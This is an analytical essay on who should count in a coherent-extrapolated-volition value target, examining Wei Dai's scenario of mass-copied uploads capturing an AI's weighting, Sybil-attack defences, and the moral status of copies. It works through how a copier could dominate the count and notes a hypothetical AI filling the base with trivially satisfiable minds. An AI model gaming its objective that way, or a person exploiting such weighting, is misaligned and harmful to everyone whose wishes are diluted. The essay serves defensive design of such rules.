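# Sybil resistance and proof of personhood as precedents for deciding who counts in an AI's value target

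## Whose wishes an AI would count, and how copying could capture the count

Some proposals for a very powerful AI would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Any such proposal needs a membership rule specifying which people the AI consults and how much weight each of them carries. For ordinary humans the rule looks easy: everyone alive counts once. It gets harder if minds can run on computers, because anyone with enough hardware can duplicate such a mind, and a person with a thousand duplicates may be counted a thousand times. Engineers who build computer networks have long defended against a similar trick, in which one participant poses as many, but they designed their defences against pretence, and a copied mind may not be pretending.

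### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that if builders could give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) any aim, it should do what humanity would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. "Volition" here means what a person wants underneath a mistaken choice. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box B would serve his volition, though it would go against his decision.

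To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI would model their mind and work out how their wishes would change with more facts, more arguments and better self-knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea on a website for technical explanations, lists these three directions. The AI would do this for everybody, allow for people's influence on one another, and look for agreement, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. Coherence increases as more people want the same thing and want it more strongly, and decreases as others object. The AI should not intervene where wishes do not cohere. For example, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the extrapolating AI should prevent that, but people will still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not choose one.

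The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines. The AI cannot find the base by extrapolating, because it needs to know whose wishes to extrapolate before it can start. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* adopts from earlier work a list of three choices that designers cannot leave to the AI: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). CEV defers almost every moral question to people's better-informed selves, but it settles standing at the outset. Yudkowsky would start with humanity's billions "as they exist today" and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees, in a later round.

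No one is about to carry out CEV. Arbital advises against it for a first attempt at advanced AI and suggests that a project might agree on it for a second. Recent work treats it as a predecessor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares its concern with human flourishing but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) keeps CEV's move from people's present preferences to idealized ones and adds constraints, including honesty and lawfulness, that no extrapolated wish may override. Such constraints would limit the damage from a badly chosen extrapolation base but would not help anyone choose a better one. CEV remains the clearest place to study that choice because so much in it depends on who is in the base.

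### Why existing humans, and why equally

Yudkowsky gives two kinds of reason for counting only people and counting them all equally, one of which is fairness. AI programmers, he writes, are ordinary people who have earned no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He asks what advice he could give them that they would also want him, an atheist American Jew, to follow. If he told them to consult only people like himself, they would tell him to consult only people like them. Advice that both sides can accept has to include everyone in the world. A character named Dennis, who thinks he should own the planet, fails the same test because a third party who has to leave their own name out of the advice has no reason to put Dennis's name in.

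The other reason for equal weight is that Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions, and equal weight gives them an option they can all accept. Arbital calls it a Schelling point, meaning an option that people converge on without bargaining because each expects the others to pick it. Before the AI has computed anything, Alice has no good way to persuade Carol and Dennis that her extrapolated wishes should govern rather than Bob's, so extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious remaining option.

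The same page explains why the base stops at living humans. They can widen the base later if their extrapolated selves favour it, whereas a wider base chosen at the start would be built in even if it turned out to be a mistake. Politics matters too, because animals are not sponsoring the project or threatening to oppose it, and dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object to being left out. The base does include small children, uncontacted tribes and anyone frozen at death whom medicine could still revive. They have no power now, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were excluded, and excluding them would complicate a simple boundary.

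A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the line is so natural. Others could argue just as sincerely for weighting people by their present influence, for counting every human who has ever lived, or for counting future generations. The commenter also argues that equal weight is an odd way to keep the peace, since it takes influence from the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to cause trouble. This is a fair objection to the argument from peace, but a weaker one to the argument from fairness, which never depended on what powerful people would accept.

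Neither argument excludes copies. A running copy of a person will live in the future that the AI shapes, and it can protest, withdraw its support or join the opposition. The simple line was meant to avoid questions like whether a copy is "alive" or "human". On a natural reading of Yudkowsky's reasons, every copy belongs in the base at full weight.

### Wei Dai's scenario

Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose 1998 scheme for digital money was later cited in the Bitcoin paper, wrote a short story about this gap called "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit". It appeared on the discussion site LessWrong on 3 June 2010, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

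Suppose that in 2045 Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first machine intelligence to the Singularity Institute, the organisation that published Yudkowsky's paper. The Institute's AI is in its last tests and will start extrapolating humanity's volition in a week. Dr. Evil has learned to scan a brain and emulate it on a computer, but these emulations, called uploads, run too slowly to help him catch up.

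Then Dr. Evil sees that he may not have to. The Institute's AI will weigh all humans equally, and an upload of a human is presumably human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, everyone else on Earth will share less than one per cent of the total weight. His machines have room for only a few hundred uploads, but a compressed archive that repeats one file a trillion times takes up little more space than the file itself. He still worries that the AI might treat a trillion identical minds as one, so he gives each copy a small, unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies now differ, but they still have so much in common that all trillion just fit. He then waits for the week to pass.

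The arithmetic supports this claim. If a copier has *k* copies and there are *n* other people, the copies hold *k*/(*k* + *n*) of the weight. Against a trillion copies, the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would hold about 0.8%. Dr. Evil could dominate with far fewer copies. Slightly more than 8.2 billion would give him a majority, and about 74 billion would give him nine-tenths of the weight.

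Each extra vote also takes him very little storage. Suppose an upload fills a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and he has room for 300 of them. If he fit a trillion copies into that space, each would have roughly 300 kilobytes for whatever is unique to it, about the size of a small photograph.

Wei Dai meant the story as further evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Wei Dai saw that view as the philosophy underneath CEV. Readers mostly took the story as a bug report instead. The post had drawn 194 comments by February 2018, with many commenters suggesting fixes such as treating near-identical minds as a cluster or counting the population of some earlier year.

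### Whether the copies would really win

Copying a zealot to capture the count is more dangerous than copying a would-be tyrant. Some readers doubted that copying would work at all, because a trillion Dr. Evils who each want to rule the world are rivals, and their wishes might cancel out. This is probably right for a pure egoist, and Yudkowsky had already described the mechanism. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, he writes, while Gandhi's love for everyone adds to the love of anyone who feels the same. But shared wishes add up whatever their content, so a trillion copies of a zealot who wants one particular creed to rule would all pull the same way.

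A better doubt is that CEV is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky expects a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity to be able to counter a minor and confused preference of 60%, and he wants blocking something to be easier than bringing it about. The remaining 0.8% might therefore be able to stop the worst outcomes, but this seems unlikely, because copies of a determined person would have wishes as clear and strong as the original's. Later in the same paper, however, Yudkowsky takes the rules about coherence and influence out of the AI's starting design, partly so that a strong enough win could rewrite that design altogether. He concedes that if 80% of humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he calls this "a real possibility" that he would not try to rule out in advance.

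Under some ways of combining wishes, a copier would need far less than a majority. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts an argument from Thomas Cederborg about the parliamentary model, a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In its original form, each delegate has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make life hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 to the others, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, so they would do better to hand over all the world's resources in exchange for a promise of no harm. To make up 1% of a count that includes 8.2 billion other people, a copier with such wishes needs about 83 million copies, less than a ten-thousandth of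 Dr. Evil's trillion. Yudkowsky treats the argument as a conclusive reason not to start the bargaining from that lottery. It also means that anyone drafting a membership rule can't ignore even a tiny share of the count without knowing how wishes will be combined.

The AI itself could do the copying. Moret, who wants the extrapolation base to include all sentient beings, digital minds among them, considers an AI tasked with satisfying everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those, and disregard everybody else. Moret's remedy is to have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of the beings who exist at that moment, so that present members decide which minds come next. This should stop the AI from filling the base with such minds on its own initiative, but it doesn't stop Dr. Evil, whose copies already exist when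 the AI makes its first decision.

### The Sybil attack

Dr. Evil's plan resembles what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one entity gains extra influence by appearing under many identities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity, which is a real participant in a network, from an identity, which is a name or record under which a participant appears to the others. Many networks are safe only if different identities belong to different entities. A user who stores a file with five strangers can lose four of them and still recover the file, but if one machine is answering to all five names, the user has a single copy and does not know it. Sybil resistance is any property of a system that stops extra identities from bringing extra influence.

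Public consultations have the same problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Fortune, 2021). A 19-year-old in California had sent more than 7.7 million of them in support of the rules, about a third of all comments received. On the other side, a broadband industry group paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

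Designers have three main types of defence against Sybil attacks. Attestation relies on a trusted party to certify that each identity belongs to a distinct, eligible entity. Douceur proved that a large network without such a party cannot realistically rule out Sybil attacks. Resource weighting gives influence in proportion to something scarce, such as computing power or money, so extra identities add no influence without extra resources. Proof of personhood aims to give each living human exactly one credential, often without revealing who they are.

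In the California case, investigators settled the count by tracing 7.7 million comments to one student, since the comments clearly did not express 7.7 million opinions. An investigator who traced a trillion uploads to Dr. Evil would still have to decide how many participants there were.

### The test case

An invented register of 11,000 entries makes it possible to try every candidate rule on the same numbers. It lists 1,000 living humans, 9,000 running copies of one of those humans (the copier), 100 people whose bodies have died and who have one upload each, and 900 forged records with no mind behind them. The copies have lived apart for a year.

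| Group | Entries | Share by headcount | What stands behind each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans other than the copier | 999 | 9.1% | A person with a living body |
| The copier | 1 | under 0.1% | A person with a living body |
| Copies of the copier | 9,000 | 81.8% | A running digital mind with a year of its own experience |
| Single uploads | 100 | 0.9% | A digital mind, the only one of its kind, whose original body has died |
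| Forged records | 900 | 8.2% | Nobody |

The simplest rule is headcount, which gives every entry one unit of weight. The copier's line, meaning the copier and all the copies, then holds 9,001 of 11,000 units, or 81.8%. Without the copies, the register would have 2,000 entries and the copier would hold 0.05% of the weight. The copies reduce the share held by the other 999 living humans from just under half to 9.1%, although nobody has removed or altered their entries. The copier's line also exceeds the 80% at which Yudkowsky imagined a bloc voting everyone else out.

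The 9,000 copies in the register are harder to dismiss than Dr. Evil's. His sat compressed in an archive, so one could reply that a stored file is not a person, or that a trillion nearly identical files amount to one. The 9,000 are running, and after a year apart they have different memories and perhaps different friends and jobs, though they probably still agree with the copier on most large questions. The example includes the 100 single uploads because nobody has gained any weight by making them. A rule that stops the copier by excluding all digital minds also excludes these people, who have no living body to be counted in instead. The forged records are the familiar problem from computer security, and a rule that admits them fails however it treats the copies.

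Nobody has held a count like this, and digital minds are still a subject for forecasts. Even forecasters run into the counting problem. Designing *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, involved considering whether to give respondents an assumption about how to tell one digital mind from another. The evidence for or against any membership rule therefore comes from experience with systems that count humans, machines or money, and from argument about how far that experience applies to minds that can be copied.

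## Deciding whether a copy is a false identity or another person

Before choosing any protection, the drafter of a membership rule has to decide whether the copier's 9,000 copies are false identities or additional people. Defences against Sybil attacks assume that one entity controls many identities. If so, deleting the surplus identities wrongs nobody. But a running copy may be an entity in its own right. In that case, the 9,000 extra names on the register belong to 9,000 extra participants, and a defence that deletes the names shuts those participants out.

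The distinction also affects the copier's share. If an inspector removes the 900 forged records and keeps every entry with a mind behind it, the inspector has done everything a traditional Sybil defence requires. But this increases the majority held by the copier's line from 81.8% to 89.1% (9,001 of 10,100 units).

### Four kinds of extra entry

An extra entry could be a forged record, a stored copy, a copy running in lockstep with others, or a copy that has diverged from them.

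Excluding a forged record wrongs no one. CEV is somewhat resistant to forgery, because the AI has to model a mind to extrapolate its wishes, and a name alone gives it nothing to model. A forger would have to supply something the AI would mistake for evidence of a mind, such as invented letters or a doctored brain scan.

A stored copy is a file that someone could run as a mind, but it has no experiences while nobody is running it. Counting every file at full weight would let people gain influence by storing copies of themselves, as Dr. Evil planned to do. But a file may hold the only remaining version of someone, which puts that person in much the same position as people frozen at death whom medicine could still revive, and Yudkowsky's base includes them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about how humans and digital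 minds might live together, compare running an emulation of a person to that person's waking from a coma. They also want developers to store enough information about the most advanced AIs to revive them, and suggest a storage budget of perhaps 0.1% of what it costs to run the AI. This is a reason to protect stored minds from deletion, although deleting a backup doesn't end anyone's life if the same person is running elsewhere. It doesn't follow that every backup file should have a vote.

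The drafter would also have to say how long a mind can pause before it counts as stored, because many digital minds may run only part-time. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a set of forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) assumes that an AI designed for friendship would be active for about six hours a week.

Copies run in lockstep, having the same thought at the same moment, if they start from the same state, receive the same inputs and run on machines reliable enough to keep them identical. Copies that receive different inputs diverge and form different memories. The 9,000 copies on the register have diverged because they have lived apart for a year.

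### Whether duplicates add anything

Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once. The second run adds experience of exactly the same character as the first's. On this view, torturing two copies running in lockstep is twice as bad as torturing one.

A copier could easily exploit a rule that made influence follow the quantity of experience, though Bostrom and Shulman do not propose one. They do hold that a faster mind has more experience in the same period, so under such a rule a copier could gain weight by buying faster hardware, without making more copies. If the 9,000 copies ran at ten times human speed while everyone else stayed at normal speed, the copier and the copies would together hold 90,001 of 91,100 units, or 98.8%, even with the forgeries removed.

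Twice the experience does not necessarily mean two people, either. In their earlier paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that an exact or nearly exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. Someone could accept that pain in two copies running in lockstep is twice as bad as pain in one, and still give the pair a single vote because the two could never decide differently.

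The opposite view is that exact duplicates add little or nothing. Wei Dai, who later wrote the story about Dr. Evil, argued for it in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, without claiming to have settled the matter. In the thought experiment, the reader lives in a simulated world that 100 servers are running in perfect synchrony. The organisation maintaining them has almost run out of money. It can either shut down 99 servers and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way (1 × 1 or 0.01 × 100), so anyone who values each copy equally should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would too, which suggests that the first copy matters far more than the other 99.

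One reader put this preference down to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last $100, so the explanation already assumes that the first copy is worth more than the hundredth. A different commenter made a stronger objection. If duplicates added nothing and further copies were certain to survive elsewhere, the organisation could switch off all 100 servers and spend the money on a good time, and nobody would have lost anything. The commenter still thought this worse than either of the original options. The intuition behind Wei Dai's view is also hard to dismiss. In another reader's example, there are nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight of the ten have to die. Choosing eight Bobs, so that one Bob and one Alice survive, seems better than drawing lots.

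A drafter doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it concerns only copies in lockstep. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* observed that the puzzle goes away once the copies diverge. A rule that counted lockstep copies as one would also be easy to evade, since a copier could use Dr. Evil's trick of showing each copy a different photograph.

The drafter could try to close this gap by discounting copies for similarity. One participant in the same discussion would count extra copies only to the extent that they contain different information. After a year apart, each of the 9,000 copies would then count as a small fraction of a full unit. But the same principle would give less weight to identical twins who grew up together, or to members of a close religious community, because they resemble one another, and few people would accept that. If digital minds can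 be persons at all, it is hard to deny that 9,000 copies who have lived separately for a year are 9,000 persons.

### Systems with no obvious unit

Some philosophers doubt that digital minds come in countable units. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider AI systems that could split into any number of identical copies, merge again, or restore themselves from an earlier saved state. "One person, one vote" works for humans because each of them has one body and remains a single individual. If a system can divide and recombine at will, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear answer to how many persons there are, and they leave open how many votes it should have. If such a system were on a register, the count could change from one day to the next without any births or deaths.

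Today's AI systems raise this problem, although the uploads in the test case avoid it because each is a separate emulation and none of them merge. A user sees one name and one continuous conversation, but *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists what may lie underneath, including model weights (the numbers that a model learned in training), short-lived computing processes, retrieved memories, safety filters and multiple calls to models. Being familiar with a system does not help people decide what to count. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that people can recognise Anthropic's model Claude by its manner without deciding whether they are talking to the abstract model, one execution of it, a conversation or the larger software around it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) leaves open the possibility that a language model hosts several kinds of mind at once.

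Suppose one model runs on ten clusters of processors that together hold a million conversations. There is one individual if we count models, ten if we count clusters, and a million if we count conversations. An engineer can't settle the matter by looking inside a cluster. A cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, often interweaves the computations for many replies. Assume that the computation behind one reply would be conscious if it ran by itself. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, sets out two accounts of what happens when many such computations are interwoven. On one account the cluster can contain many minds, and on the other it contains at most one. Shiller finds both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

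Lawyers face a version of the same problem when they want to hold somebody responsible for an AI's actions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and some of the other AIs involved no longer exist. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out AI agents as lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identity is harder to establish because AIs copy themselves, work in swarms, cooperate across models, change piece by piece and disappear, and because nobody can read their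 goals directly.

Arbel and colleagues would define an agent by shared goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing only Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as one agent. If Betty cares only about herself, the law has to treat them as two. By this test, a zealot's copies would count as one agent and an egoist's as several. But under political equality, a married couple who agree about everything still have two votes, as do two members of the same party. The shared-goals test suits deterrence, but using it to decide who belongs to the extrapolation base would penalise people for agreeing.

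The paper's proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is meant to make counting unnecessary. An A-corp would be a legal entity with a unique number, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could issue limited permissions, such as letting one copy spend up to $100 and another only inspect settings. A bank would check the permission without having to determine whether two copies were the same agent. Because AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that shared those goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of resources.

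A-corps could work well for liability, and according to the paper, the proposal doesn't depend on AIs being conscious or persons. But the number of A-corps would show how many legal entities people had registered, so it couldn't serve as a membership count. Because the main obstacle to registering more would be the cost of setting them up, giving each one a vote would come close to selling votes.

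Forecasters have to count, so they must choose a unit. Shiller considers four units, and each would give a copier a different way to gain weight in the value target if a membership rule adopted it.

| Unit | What it measures | How a copier could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct individuals | Separate AI individuals | Start more copies |
| Cognitive work | Basic computations | Buy more or faster hardware |
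| Welfare | Conscious states, or states that feel good or bad | Build minds with more intense feelings |
| Social significance | Effects on human society | Put more AIs into conversation with people |

Shiller mainly counts individuals, identified by the relationships they occupy, so a cluster that supports a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred minds however many processors it uses. The median forecast for 2030 is about 4.8 million digital minds, and the upper end of the 95% range is 2.3 billion. These are AIs with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, and they may not be conscious. The choice of unit also affects which minds seem to matter most. Participants in simulations are among the most numerous, but virtual friends and robot pets rank highest in the median forecast when Shiller weights each mind by its running time and its number of mind-like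 traits. A convenient unit does little harm in a forecast if readers know what it is, but in a membership rule it would affect how power is distributed.

### Equal moral status

A being has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake. A drafter might want to deny this status to copies, either because they run on computers or because somebody made them by copying. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that rule out both reasons, taking them from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Each principle compares two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

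- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if they differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

The substrate principle rules out excluding an upload because it isn't biological. The ontogeny principle rules out excluding the copier's copies because they aren't originals, and it gives them the same status as the 100 single uploads. Both principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks that no computer can be conscious could accept them and still give the copies no status. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

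Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person, which requires a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree is an equal, and having more of either does not raise their standing. They think today's AI systems lack these capacities, but future ones could have them without feeling anything. An upload that still reasoned and chose as the original person did would presumably qualify, and so would each of its copies.

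Bostrom and Shulman allow for possible exceptions. On some theories, a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as they may for pets and babies. A copy with a family might then have higher status than one that nobody knows, but this gives no general reason to rank copies below originals.

### Equal status without equal weight

Copies can be full persons without each receiving a full unit of influence. Most of the candidate membership rules depend on this distinction. Without it, a drafter would have to either deny that the copies are persons or give their line 89.1% of the weight. Bostrom and Shulman argue that beings with equal moral status can deserve different treatment. A doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more from it, and parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Children have full moral status, yet countries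 do not let them vote.

Bostrom and Shulman's argument about political power is mainly practical. They write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person ...". Otherwise, whoever could make the most voters would win elections. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even if similar minds with a different origin kept full power. This would reduce both the incentive to make the copies and the damage they could do.

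The incentive argument works only if copiers know about the limit beforehand. A limit set after the copying can still contain the damage, but it can't deter the copiers. No one in the test case has broken a law, so the drafter also can't justify giving the copies a lower weight as a penalty.

In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom offer a test that does not depend on wrongdoing. They ask whether people would accept the same arrangement for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. If humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they would probably change their constitutions so that the person who could afford the most "voting-clones" did not win every election, perhaps by making the creator share one vote with the duplicates. If that change would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds too. This is the best argument for separating weight from status, because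 it bases the lower weight on the ability to multiply at will, and a human with that ability would face the same limit. It does not support reducing the weight of the 100 single uploads, who have not multiplied.

### The danger of a lower caste

One objection is that "equal status, unequal weight" is a euphemism for a caste system. Bostrom and Shulman say that the most important purpose of the non-discrimination principles is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste", but that the principles may need limits for society to reach a workable and broadly acceptable arrangement. Defenders of earlier hierarchies also appealed to what was workable. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

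Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use the word "caste" for a different proposal, which would grade persons by how sentient they are. They object that this would be arbitrary, because sentience has nothing to do with the capacities that make someone a person. A limit on the combined weight of copies is easier to defend on this point, because the number of copies directly affects whether one person can capture the count. But the objection would fully apply to a rule that gave every digital mind half a unit for being digital.

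The objection is strongest from the point of view of a single copy. She has her own memories, friends and job, but almost no say because 8,999 others share her origin. A child in her position could fairly reply that she never chose to be one of so many, but a copy's answer is more complicated because she remembers choosing. Bostrom and Shulman note that people hold adults responsible for what they did years earlier, and that related AI instances could be more alike than one person is at widely separated times, so instances might share rights and responsibilities. This seems reasonable for copies who remember agreeing to the plan. The argument doesn't apply to someone whose file a thief stole and copied, and it becomes weaker as the copies become less alike.

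Low weight could also expose the copies to exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Limiting the copies' combined influence would remove one way they might protect themselves.

This matters more in CEV than in an election. A child without a vote still has legal rights, courts to enforce them and adults who care. Under CEV, a member with very little weight would depend heavily on the goodwill of everyone else. Equal moral status alone might give copies very little in practice, so a drafter who reduces their weight should protect them in some other way, for example through constraints against cruelty that no extrapolated wish can override. Unequal weight is defensible with such protection.

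### Admitting fakes and shutting out persons

A membership rule can wrongly admit entries that represent nobody or wrongly exclude real persons, and the two mistakes harm different people. Admitting the 900 forged records reduces every real member's share by 8.2% and gives that weight to whoever controls the forgeries. Each member loses little and may not notice. Once the forgeries are gone, excluding the 100 single uploads raises everyone else's share by only 1% and leaves those 100 people with nothing.

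Wrongly admitting the copies and wrongly excluding them would both be serious mistakes. If the copies have no inner life and are not persons on any other ground, but the rule admits them at full weight, the 999 other living humans and the 100 single uploads are left with 10.9% of the total weight instead of the 99.9% they should hold. If the copies are persons but the rule treats them as fakes, it excludes 9,000 of the 10,100 persons on the register. Admitting the copies but limiting their combined weight would reduce the harm from both mistakes, though it would not remove either.

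The mistakes also differ in how easy they are to correct. If the rule wrongly gives one line a large majority, that majority must consent to any later correction. If it wrongly excludes someone, the remaining members could still decide to admit them, as Yudkowsky hopes extrapolated humanity might do for other beings. This favours caution about admitting large blocs at full weight. But the excluded would have to rely on people whose own shares would shrink by admitting them, and might have no way to prove that they deserved a place. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar fear this outcome for any test of sentience, since an AI could become a person without humans realising it and might be unable to show them.

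## Having an authority certify each member

Attestation is the most direct defence against Sybil attacks, and engineers who recommend it usually cite Douceur's 2002 paper. Douceur proved a lot about what goes wrong without a certifier but said almost nothing about how a certifier should do its job, which the copies make difficult.

### What strangers cannot prove to each other

Douceur imagines a network of entities that can communicate only by broadcasting messages. "Correct" entities follow the rules, while "faulty" ones do anything their resources allow. Entities can't see who sent a message, only an identity, such as a fingerprint of a cryptographic key, that stays the same from one message to the next. Each correct entity presents one identity, and an ideal system would accept all of those and no counterfeits. Douceur deliberately makes conditions easy for the defenders by assuming that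 every message from a correct entity arrives and that no attacker can break the encryption. A defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network.

An entity that wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur's four lemmas cover the case where there is no trusted agency.

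Lemmas 1 and 2 concern direct tests. Two strangers can prove that they are different people only by doing something one person could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles before a deadline or storing two large blocks of random data. According to Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If the system has to admit cheap laptops, a machine fifty times as powerful can get fifty identities. Under Lemma 2, the tester must also examine every identity at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can pass the test under one name, free up the machine and pass again under another, without limit. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but members then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they belong.

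The other two lemmas concern vouching. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. By Lemma 3, a group of at least *q* attackers can then create as many identities as it likes. A smaller group can do the same if its resources match those of *q* weak participants plus one more for each attacker, because it can get *q* identities through the direct tests and have them vouch for the rest.

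Lemma 4 shows that even one weak attacker can gain many identities if machines don't coordinate when they test newcomers. If there are 1,000 correct machines and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, the attacker can pass the tests of ten machines under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass the tests of another ten under a second name, and so on until it has 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 accepted identities. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can then tolerate only one faulty entity in 300.

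A network can do without an authority only if all its members have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the whole system. Douceur concludes that no large network can meet these conditions, which leaves a "logically centralized" authority. This authority doesn't have to be a single office, and a network may depend on one without its designers noticing. A system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on the company behind the hardware.

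The vouching condition cannot work in the test case. If the copier and the copies might vouch dishonestly, the threshold has to be above 9,001. But the register has only 1,099 other real people, so nobody could join without support from the copier or the copies.

*On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, by Bazzi and Konjevod, tries to get around Douceur's conclusion by using physical location, which his model leaves out. A machine can delay its reply to a signal and so appear farther away than it is, but it cannot make the reply arrive early. If two honest beacons are 1,000 kilometres apart, a machine within 500 kilometres of one cannot appear to be within 500 kilometres of the other. A network can therefore calculate a minimum number of distinct machines behind a group of identities, even if it cannot identify the duplicates. The method is clever for file storage,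 but it would count minds by where their hardware is. A copier could be counted several times by renting computers on several continents, and 100 unrelated uploads in one data centre might look like a single participant.

### What the certifier has to know already

Douceur's authority vouches for "a one-to-one correspondence between entity and identity", but Douceur "offers no method of ensuring such uniqueness", as Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. They add that in practice somebody has to check uniqueness by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The survey sorted 90 papers by how they handled the Sybil problem, and about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

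This is a fair description but not much of a criticism. Douceur was asking whether strangers could manage without an authority, so he assumed the authority rather than explaining it. He also assumed a set of separate entities, without defining what makes two of them separate, because for computers on a network the answer is usually obvious. If each of the 9,000 copies ran on its own computer and used one name, Douceur's model would count them as 9,000 correct entities, and there would be no Sybil attack.

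### Certifying people

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known recent plan for proof of personhood. Each issuer, which might be a government, company or charity, would give each person at most one credential, usable on many websites.

At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. It can inspect an existing document such as a passport, take a body measurement, or rely on vouching by people who have already enrolled. Adler and colleagues warn that vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they have not enrolled before, since somebody with two separate social circles might get two credentials. An issuer that relies on tax numbers can mark a number as used without recording which credential its owner received.

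The applicant then adds one public key to the issuer's list and keeps the matching private key secret. To use the credential on a website, they give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a private key matching some key on the list without revealing which one. The website also receives a "nullifier", a number computed from the credential and the website's identity. This number is the same on every visit, so the site can refuse to open a second account, but it differs between sites, so two websites cannot use it to track the same person.

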